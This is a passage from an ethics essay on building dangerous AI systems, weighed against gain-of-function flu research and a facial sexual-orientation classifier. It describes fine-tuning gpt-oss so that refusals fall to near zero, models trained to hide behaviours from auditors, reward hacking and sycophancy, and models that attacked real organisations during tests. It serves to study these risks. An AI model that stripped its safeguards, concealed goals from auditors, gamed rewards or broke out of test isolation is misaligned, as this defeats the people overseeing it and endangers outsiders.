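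It is harder to show that the paper changed policy. The Future of Life Institute discussed the case alongside a 2023 White House order on AI. The order mentioned chemical and biological threats, but it covered AI in general, and by then people had many other reasons to worry about AI. The next administration revoked it. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June workshop as a response to a 2018 recommendation from its scientific advisers, so the organisation was interested in AI well before the paper appeared.

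The same OPCW report recommends drawing up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI. It also recommends that the organisation explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals related to known weapons, to prepare for new threats. Such mapping is fairly close to what Urbina and his colleagues did, except that the people doing it would be responsible for preventing chemical weapons, though they would still have to guard the results.

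### The comparison with computer security

In *Unethical Research*, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy made a general case for studying malevolent AI. Computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy think publishing both keeps the field in balance. By 2016 there were hundreds of papers on how to make AI safe but, as far as they knew, none on how somebody might make a malevolent AI on purpose, so they set out to fill that gap.

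Most of what they described concerns organisations rather than code. They warned about projects that escape expert oversight and about secret development with software that outsiders can't inspect. They also listed who might want a malevolent AI, from armies and criminals to doomsday cults. The list ends with AI safety researchers, who, if unethical, might build "problematic AI" to justify their funding and keep their jobs. There is no sign that any of the researchers discussed here did this, but the possibility is a good reason for someone who doesn't depend on the funding to judge whether a dangerous system is worth building.

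Pistono and Yampolskiy left out only those details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable". They were therefore willing to publish something new that criminals could use, as long as the problem could be fixed quickly. Security researchers often work this way. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the company that makes it, waits for a fix and then publishes. Criminals can read about the flaw too, but by then most users can install the fix.

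Developers can fix some AI problems. A company can change a model that runs on its own computers, and after the break-ins of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could tighten the isolation of their tests. But nobody can send a fix to everyone who has downloaded a model's weights. If the problem is that a stranger might follow a published design and build a malevolent AI, there is no product to fix. The weaknesses that concerned Pistono and Yampolskiy would take years of legislation to correct, and they thought a worldwide ban on closed-source software was extremely unlikely.

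The comparison with security research is also weaker for someone who builds a new model than for someone who examines an existing one. A security researcher usually finds a flaw in software that people already use, so criminals might have found it without her, whereas someone who trains a malevolent AI creates a new danger.

Unless flaws are repaired quickly, the rule in *Unethical Research* allows researchers to publish only what is obvious or useless to criminals. Such publications still have some value, because knowledge can help defenders without helping attackers. But the rule excludes the publications security researchers value most, which are detailed accounts of attacks that work.

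### The harmful versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is one of the better cases for building something dangerous. Developers who released open models had often reported the rate at which those models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that these rates describe the model as released, not after an attacker with the weights has retrained it. They wanted to know how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss.

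The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For comparison, they tested other companies' open models and OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

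The extra training improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open model that could also browse the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

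The training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated computer network without hints. The harmful version of gpt-oss mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI also learned that one of its precautions, cutting several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, had achieved little. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which is similar to gpt-oss in general ability but was trained without this cut. The two models did about equally well in biology. This finding would be useful to a company that relied on such a cut to keep an open model safe.

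The tests may have underestimated the danger, because a real attacker might have better training data and better tools. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help carry out an attack. But the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

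Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging an open model only by what it adds to the models already available, because a long series of small additions could make open models very dangerous. Even if the tests were good, they covered one model in August 2025, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

The researchers kept the altered weights private and published only an outline of their method. They recognised that even this could help attackers, but thought the benefits of openness were greater. Their case is strong mainly because OpenAI was about to give everyone the original weights. Attackers could soon have tried the same thing, so it was better for OpenAI to try it first.

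### Looking for hidden behaviour

Other researchers study models that they have deliberately given flaws. They often call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study to understand humans.

These models are useful for testing auditors. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. When researchers have planted the flaw themselves, they know what the auditor ought to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for this purpose. The researchers gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour.

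The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and audited each model 16 times with each set.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
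| Conversation, and results from Petri, an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The agent did worse with the supposed honesty tool than with no extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from the noise, or drew no conclusion from what it found. A company that had tested a tool only in isolation could have added it to its safety checks and made them worse.

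Even the best figure isn't very reassuring, since an auditor with ten guesses still failed more than 40% of the time. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the best tool, auditors succeeded in 86.6% of audits in the easiest group, but the tool gave them almost no advantage in the hardest. Knowing which models are hard to audit helps auditors, but it could also show someone how to hide a flaw.

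Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, their training data and the software that produced them, so that other researchers could compare auditing tools on the same models. Releasing the models is deployment, so the argument that they will never be deployed can't justify it. A better defence is that models with these flaws are unlikely to do much damage, and that releasing them makes the results easier to check.

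### Testing a training method

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model to test whether a training method makes existing flaws better or worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies methods that train a model to give similar answers when a question changes slightly or when it answers more than once. Developers like these methods because nobody has to write the correct answers. But a model can be consistently wrong, and training it to be consistent might make this worse.

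Africa and Mani, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, made 108 flawed models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested seven training methods by comparing how often the models misbehaved before and after the training. One flaw was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic model might agree with a user who says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Another was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly.

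All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Depending on the method, it fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. But two methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could have concluded that the training was safe and ended up with a more sycophantic model.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Some methods have the model write several answers, pick the one with the highest score and train the model on it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection favours bad answers if answers with higher scores are more likely to be bad. As a simple example, suppose that a share $q$ of a model's answers are sycophantic and that these always score higher than the honest ones. If the model writes $k$ answers, it picks an honest one only if all $k$ are honest, so

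$$P(\text{picks a sycophantic answer}) = 1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and it writes three and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The chance that the chosen answer is sycophantic is 87.5% if sycophantic answers always score higher, and 12.5% if honest ones do.

However, the experiments suggested that selection was usually not the main cause. It mattered more for sycophancy, but much of the reduction in the other flaws came from training the models on their own answers, even without selecting among them. There is less evidence for the largest models, which Africa and Mani trained only once in each configuration, compared with five times for the smaller ones. They also left out any model that failed to develop the intended flaw.

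Developers can act on this result without running any of the flawed models. They only have to know that consistency training can increase sycophancy, and check for it. The reply to the dilemma best fits cases like this, where the finding is useful to developers and of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

### Safer ways to learn the same thing

Valuable knowledge doesn't justify building a dangerous system if the builder could have got the same knowledge from a safer one. Often she can choose a milder flaw. For example, a test of whether an auditor can discover a hidden habit may work about as well with flattery as with sabotage.

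She can also use a smaller model, which would usually do less damage if it escaped. But some flaws may not appear reliably in small models. One is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The problem was generally more severe in larger models. The study also found that developers could usually avoid it by stopping the training earlier, which reduced the model's performance on the intended task by less than 10%. Someone who had studied only small models might have missed both the problem and the way to avoid it.

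Yet Africa and Mani produced emergent misalignment in models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The two results may not conflict, since Africa and Mani left out the models in which it didn't appear, and researchers don't all measure it the same way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write that the usual scores depend on which questions researchers ask, who judges the answers and how bad an answer must be to count. Some models may also score badly because training has made them less capable, without making them misaligned in any interesting sense. When Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, models with similar overall scores behaved very differently.

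Poor measurement weakens the case for building a large flawed model, because a builder who can't tell what is wrong with a small one probably won't learn much from a bigger one. It would be sensible to improve the tests on small models first, and to use a larger model only if the small ones clearly can't answer the question.

Simulation can make a test safer without changing the model. Wallace and colleagues used imitation networks, so a successful attack wouldn't damage a real company. But these networks were simpler than real corporate ones, and a model might behave differently on a real one. A simulated target protects outsiders only if the model can't reach the real internet, as Anthropic discovered when its models attacked real organisations during exercises about fictional ones.

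Another option is to tell an ordinary model to behave as if it had the flaw. This creates no new weights for anyone to steal, and it may be enough to find out whether human reviewers would notice the behaviour. It is less useful for studying how training affects a flaw. Africa and Mani needed models whose flaws came from training, because a model told to be sycophantic may stop when the instructions are removed. Written instructions can also be harmful, since the scholar-bots consisted of little else.

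The safest option is to work the problem out on paper. If von Csefalvay is right about what specialists already knew, Urbina and his colleagues could have explained the danger without running their model. Policymakers might have paid less attention, though, and a sceptic could have said the method would never work. Analysis on paper can also lead to the wrong emphasis. The proof about selection is correct, but without the experiments Africa and Mani might have thought selection explained most of what happens in practice.

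### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Critics can object that a planted flaw may not resemble an accidental one. A researcher who trains a model to flatter people and then deny it may learn only about the effects of her own training. *AuditBench* gives this objection some support, because an audit's success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites similar findings by Szablewski and colleagues, who studied methods for examining a model's inner workings. Their results on deliberately flawed models depended strongly and unpredictably on the details of the training.

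The objection doesn't apply to the harmful versions of gpt-oss. They stood in for models that attackers would also train on purpose, so it didn't matter whether the flaw could arise naturally. The objection is more serious for research on accidents, such as a model picking up a hidden aim nobody intended.

Researchers can respond by varying how they plant the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the models to conceal it. A result that holds across all four combinations is less likely to depend on one method, although flaws that arise naturally might still differ from all the planted ones. Researchers can also try to make the models more realistic. *How to train your model organism* recommends judging them by several standards, including whether their internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

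A model with a deliberately planted flaw can show that a safety test doesn't work, even if the model is unrealistic. If an auditor can't find a crude planted flaw, nobody should rely on that auditor to find a subtle one. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that the test is good enough, because natural flaws may be harder to find.

To prove more than that, researchers would need more realistic models, which are also likely to be more dangerous. The ideal test for an auditor would be a capable model that had a harmful aim and hid it well, but that model would also do the most damage if it escaped. Sheshadri and colleagues gave up some realism by training their models to play a fictional AI system, mostly with fairly mild faults. A builder who wants more realism should be able to name a question that researchers can't answer with models like these.

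## Weighing the knowledge against the risk of escape

A builder may have a good question that she can answer well only with a dangerous system. She still has to decide whether the answer is worth the risk that the system escapes.

### The expected-value test

One way to decide is to compare expected harms. An expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On this test, she should build the system only if the harm she expects the knowledge to prevent is greater than the harm she expects an escape to cause:

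$$b \times D > p \times H$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system escapes, and $H$ is the harm it would then do. $D$ is the harm of some other disaster that the knowledge could help prevent, and $b$ is how much the knowledge lowers that disaster's probability. The probability $p$ has to include both break-outs during tests and the risk of theft, which accumulates each year she keeps the weights.

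Suppose either disaster would cause 10,000 units of harm. The builder can build the dangerous system or use a safer method, such as a smaller model or a simulation.

| | Dangerous build | Safer method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of causing a disaster | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm caused | 20 | 1 |
| Reduction in the chance of another disaster | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Expected harm prevented | 50 | 40 |
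| Net gain | 30 | 39 |

The safer method is the better choice, even though the dangerous build passes the test on its own. Compared with the safer method, the dangerous build would give her extra knowledge worth 10 units but add 19 units of risk. It would be the better choice only if its chance of causing a disaster were below 0.11%, about half the figure in the table. Doing both wouldn't help if she could learn everything from the dangerous build that she would from the safer method, because adding the dangerous build to the safer method would mean 20 more units of risk for 10 units of extra knowledge.

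So a builder can show that her project is better than doing nothing and still be wrong to go ahead with it.

### Bird flu in ferrets

Biologists have argued about numbers like these for over a decade. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. By 2014 H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and how to recognise dangerous strains in nature. They did not intend to release the altered viruses, so they could have made a version of the no-deployment argument.

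Many people were alarmed anyway. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals.

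Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the funding pause and estimated the risk. They began with accident records from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, where four staff infections occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models suggested a 5 to 60% chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in any given year.

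Past flu pandemics have infected 24 to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill 1 to 60% of those infected. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015) corrects the resulting death toll to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, which makes the expected toll 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low.

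In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied that these records are weak evidence about his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus. His staff work through airtight gloves fitted to sealed cabinets. They are vaccinated, take antiviral drugs after any incident and go into quarantine if they may have been exposed. He lowered the estimate to account for each precaution in turn.

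| Fouchier's reason for a lower estimate | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Which risk |
|---|---|---|
| No virus infections on record, and only ten people have access | 14 | Infection |
| Sealed cabinets, training and similar precautions | 10 | Infection |
| Vaccination | about 3 | Infection |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Infection |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Spread |
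| Quarantine | 100 | Spread |
| The virus passes less easily between hosts than pandemic flu | 2 | Spread |

He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. His figure is 2,000 times lower for infection and 20,000 times lower for spread, so the disagreement about spread accounts for more of the gap. Most of the difference in spread comes from the two factors of 100. Without them, his estimate would be once every 3.3 million years.

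### Why the estimates differ so much

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby object to nearly every step. They call the factor of 10 arbitrary and say that no data support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They think vaccines and drugs together would probably make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, and only if both worked against the altered virus. They also accuse Fouchier of counting some protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident records already had access to vaccines and prompt treatment.

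The absence of virus infections in the records is also weaker evidence than it looks. If something hasn't happened in $n$ laboratory-years, its highest plausible yearly rate is about $3/n$, by a standard statistical rule. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

Their best objection is that quarantine and drugs work only if somebody notices the exposure. In many past laboratory infections, nobody could identify the cause. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material from a secure laboratory to a second one because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the first laboratory's precautions didn't protect people in the second. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it ran tests believing its models were offline.

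Fouchier multiplied his factors together as if the precautions were independent, but a single oversight can defeat several of them. If one infection in 100 goes unnoticed and is then as likely to spread as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the chance of spread is at least 0.05 to 0.6%, however good the quarantine is. That is 200 times Fouchier's figure. An AI company could make the same error by multiplying the failure rates of its sandbox, monitoring and on-call staff.

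Fouchier was right that a risk assessment should take account of a particular laboratory's precautions. He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, so nature is a much more likely source of the next one. This makes the research more valuable if it helps prevent natural pandemics. Their yearly chance is about 3.3%, so if both kinds of pandemic would be equally bad, a laboratory with a 0.1% risk would break even by making natural pandemics about 3% less likely. At Fouchier's level of risk, almost any reduction would be enough.

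But one of his arguments for a low risk also reduces the benefit. He wrote that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, although he had earlier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby consider what would happen if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which they would still consider exceptionally high. But health officials who used the experiments to identify threatening strains in nature would be misled three times out of four. An AI researcher has the same difficulty if she says her flawed model is too artificial to be dangerous, because it may then be too artificial to teach her much about real models.

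Lipsitch and Inglesby also insist on comparing the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer laboratory work, vaccines and surveillance. Defenders of risky research often say it could have unforeseeable benefits, but Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that safer research could too. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base a similar demand on the Nuremberg Code, which allows experiments that risk human life only if safer means can't achieve the same benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the code is about experiments on human subjects, but Lipsitch and his co-authors think its reasoning extends to other risky research. This seems right, since dying in a pandemic that started in a laboratory is just as bad for someone who was never a research subject.

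### US policy after 2014

The government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with reviews of individual projects, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government has since become much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work on a biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. In a statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health calls this the first explicit prohibition. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign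 group Biosafety Now, reads the policy as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Projects that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding. The researchers and their institution must write an assessment of the risks and benefits, and an independent body then checks that the project doesn't fall under the ban. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, but institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report any such work they do with other funds.

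The policy also distinguishes designing a pathogen from making one. A researcher may generally use a computer to design a new biological agent, but the restrictions apply once she proposes to create it. This gives some support to the view that a design is less objectionable than the pathogen itself. But the restrictions apply even though hardly anyone who does this research plans to release a pathogen, so the government did not accept a promise not to release one as a defence for making it.

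A ban like this still depends on weighing risks and benefits, but officials have done the weighing in advance for a whole class of research. This avoids arguing over every laboratory's figures, but it also stops some projects that would have been worth the risk. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the rules will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, says in the same article that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the new review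 system are in place.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The expected-value test adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this is a serious mistake. In his view, people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others, and this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their own advantage. Traffic may meet this condition, because the pedestrians it endangers also depend on ambulances and deliveries.

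A dangerous AI system may not meet it. Suppose the dangerous build in the table threatens everyone equally, but only half the population can use what the builder learns. Each half then bears 10 units of expected harm, and one half also gets 25 units of protection. The total is still a gain of 5 units, so the build passes the test. But the unprotected half bears its share of the risk without benefiting from it or being asked to consent.

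A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that nobody could get everyone's consent. If builders needed it, they could do almost nothing, and people would die in disasters that research could have prevented, which they wouldn't have consented to either. The consequentialist can also add fairness to the test. If a loss counts double when the people who bear it get nothing in return, the unprotected half's loss becomes 20 units. The total then falls to minus 5, and the build fails the test.

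These replies answer a demand for unanimous consent, but they don't settle how much extra weight an unfair risk deserves, and it would be odd to let the builder decide that. A legislature can at least claim to speak for the people at risk, while a company that builds the system in secret gives nobody the chance to object. Such secrecy was one of METR's complaints.

### Who supplies the numbers

The person who knows most about a dangerous project usually wants to carry it out. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field, had funding for it and held a patent on a related technique. This doesn't make his figures wrong, but nearly all his assumptions lowered his estimate of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no clear personal stake to direct the assessment, as journals do when they choose reviewers. They weren't neutral either. Lipsitch had been arguing against the experiments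 for months, although the error they corrected had made their own case look weaker.

Consequentialists can accept all this, because the objection is only to who does the calculation. Refusing to calculate doesn't remove the bias. Other people can check a builder's estimate if she writes down that she puts the chance of escape at 0.2% and explains why, but not if she just calls the risk negligible. Under the 2026 policy, researchers make the first assessment, but the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they report that their work raises no concern.

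### When the answer depends on a guess

A harder problem is that nobody may know the probabilities. If the dangerous build's chance of causing a disaster is 2% instead of 0.2%, a net gain of 30 units becomes a net loss of 150, and there is no long record of accidents with comparable AI systems to rule out either figure. If the disaster could kill everyone, even a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction would be enough to settle the question. A builder can say that her research lowers the chance by that much, while a critic says that it raises it, and nobody can test either claim.

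Very low estimates are also weak because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that Fouchier's calculation is right and assigns the remaining 1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure of 0.1% a year. Her estimate should then be about 0.001% a year, or one pandemic every 100,000 years. That is over 300,000 times Fouchier's figure, and almost all of it comes from her 1% doubt. An AI company that claims a one-in-a-billion chance of escape should likewise be asked how sure it is of its reasoning.

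The consequentialist replies that a decision not to build also depends on guesses, and that the test at least shows which guesses matter. In the worked example, the size of a disaster doesn't matter. The safer method is better whether a disaster does 10,000 units of harm or 10 billion, because both options risk and prevent disasters of the same size. The builder also doesn't have to know the exact chance of escape if she can show that it is below 0.11%, the point at which the two options are equal.

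This is a good reply when the evidence clearly puts the risk on one side of that point. When credible estimates fall on both sides, as they did for bird flu, the calculation is inconclusive. It then makes sense to prefer a method whose value doesn't depend on the disputed number, even if the builder learns somewhat less from it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even an honest and careful builder can be part of a dangerous pattern if several groups could build the same system. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider groups that all want what is best for everyone, any of which could carry out a project alone. If each acts on its own judgement, the project goes ahead more often than it should.

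Suppose a project is in fact too dangerous, and each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each has a 90% chance of getting it right, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

This can happen even if none of the groups is reckless. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first group to build a dangerous system is likely to be one that underestimated the danger.

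The 65% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance would be only 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, which is still higher than any one group would expect from its own error rate.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, conclude that groups in this position should defer more to one another. The results depend on the decision rule they use. If each of the ten groups had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe project, together they would block 65% of safe projects. If six of the ten had to approve, the chance of blocking a safe project or approving a dangerous one would be well below 1%, again assuming independent errors.

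*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the conclusion and points out that history doesn't clearly support it, as the original paper concedes. People who ignored a cautious majority have sometimes been right, and a rule of deferring to the majority would have stopped them too. But wrongly holding back is usually easier to correct than wrongly going ahead, because the same group or another can build the system later. If one group goes ahead and the weights get out, the restraint of the other nine no longer protects anyone.

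A builder can't allow for the curse unless she knows what other groups have decided. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that countries learned about one another's experiments on dangerous viruses only when a journal published the results. AI companies create the same problem when they keep their internal models secret. If nine other laboratories could have trained a model and chose not to, the tenth should find out why before assuming they were too cautious.

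## Objections that do not depend on use

Suppose a builder could be certain that no test will damage anyone's computers, that nobody will steal the system or copy its design, and that she will never change her mind about releasing it. People could still complain about where she got her data, why she built the system and what the project expresses about them. The system itself might also have a complaint, if it can suffer. On the view that an act is wrong only if it harms people or puts them at risk, however, there seems to be nothing to object to.

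### People in the training data

Training a model often requires data about people, and a builder can wrong them by how she gets it. A well-known dispute of this kind began in 2017 over a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) that two Stanford University researchers had trained to tell gay people from straight people by their faces. Their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018), used photographs from an American dating website. KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* reports that they started with 130,741 public pictures and kept 35,326, which showed 14,776 people. Existing face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, and a model learned how these numbers differed between gay and straight users of the site.

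In each test, the classifier received pictures of one gay person and one straight person and had to pick out the gay one. It was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. With five pictures of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% and 83%.

The researchers' defence resembles the no-deployment argument. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang write that they "did not build a privacy-invading tool". They say they only tested methods that companies and governments already used, and published the results to warn gay people and policymakers. In some countries, a gay person who is outed could face the death penalty. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) says that he and Wang "exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it".

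This is a reasonable answer to people who feared that others would copy the method, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to being in the data. Instead of recruiting volunteers, Wang and Kosinski took pictures that users of the site had posted to find a partner. The woman whose Tinder photographs went into another classifier made the same complaint, and her complaint would be just as fair if the researchers had kept the classifier private.

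They can reply that the pictures were public, that the people in them had already stated their orientation on the site, and that the data they later published was anonymous. If they did wrong these people, the wrong was probably small. A builder can avoid it by paying volunteers who know what their pictures are for. This objection is about how a builder gets her data, so it doesn't apply to one who uses no personal data.

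Stanford's institutional review board, which vets research on human subjects, had approved the study. After the outcry, the journal's editor confirmed a further review, according to Vice's *Study That Claimed AI Could Determine a Person’s Sexuality*. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, checked the documents behind Stanford's approval because the photographs were sensitive, and cleared the paper by mid-September 2017. But a group writing as pervade_team argues in a post that researchers misunderstand what review boards are for if they cite a board's approval as proof that their methods are ethical.

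### Whether the classifier worked

Other critics objected to the results. Inside Higher Ed reports that the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights group, called the study "junk science", and that the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD both feared the study would endanger gay people.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suggest that the classifier relied on how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and used the answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. If only one wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they tossed a coin. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as hair length and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, just below the classifier's 71%. They also think that gay and straight people tend to photograph themselves from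 different angles, which changes the apparent shape of the face.

Kosinski and Wang reply that a classifier using only the outline of the face was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% accurate for women. This is weak evidence if the camera angle affects the outline too. They also say, correctly, that a classifier that relies on grooming could still expose people. But people on a dating site want others to know whom they are looking for, so the classifier may be much less accurate for someone who is hiding their sexual orientation.

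It is also easier to choose between two people than to find a small minority in a crowd. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the example of a population in which 4% of people are gay. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. The chance that someone it labels gay really is gay is then

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.9}{0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 27\%,$$

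so it would be wrong about nearly three quarters of the people it labelled gay. Kosinski and Wang point out that someone who used the classifier could label fewer people. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier about as accurate as theirs was with five pictures.

| Men with the highest scores | Gay men among them | Gay men expected in a random group of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 0.7 |
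| Top 30 | 23 | 2.1 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 7 |

A government that wanted only a few victims could therefore choose them quite accurately, if the classifier worked as well on the public as on the dating site's users. If it worked badly, a government that trusted it would also persecute many straight people. Both dangers come from outsiders who act on the published result. If Wang and Kosinski had told nobody, their work would have created neither danger, but they couldn't have warned anybody, and the complaint about consent would have remained.

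The sociologist Philip Cohen, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, didn't think the topic was off limits, but he wished the researchers had promised in the paper not to help anyone identify people without their consent. That promise would have reassured people who feared exposure, but it would have come too late for anyone who objected to being in the data.

### Intending what one will never do

A builder could also do wrong through what she intends. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gives the example of a man who plans a murder and fails only because his victim has a fatal heart attack first. The man seems about as bad as a murderer. Under Kavka's *Wrongful Intentions Principle*, it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again has done wrong,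 even if the insult never comes.

Kavka thinks nuclear deterrence could be an exception. He imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. A bluff would probably fail, since spies or leaks might expose it, so the country must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent civilians and might even destroy the human race. Kavka then argues roughly as follows.

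1. Intending to retaliate will very probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
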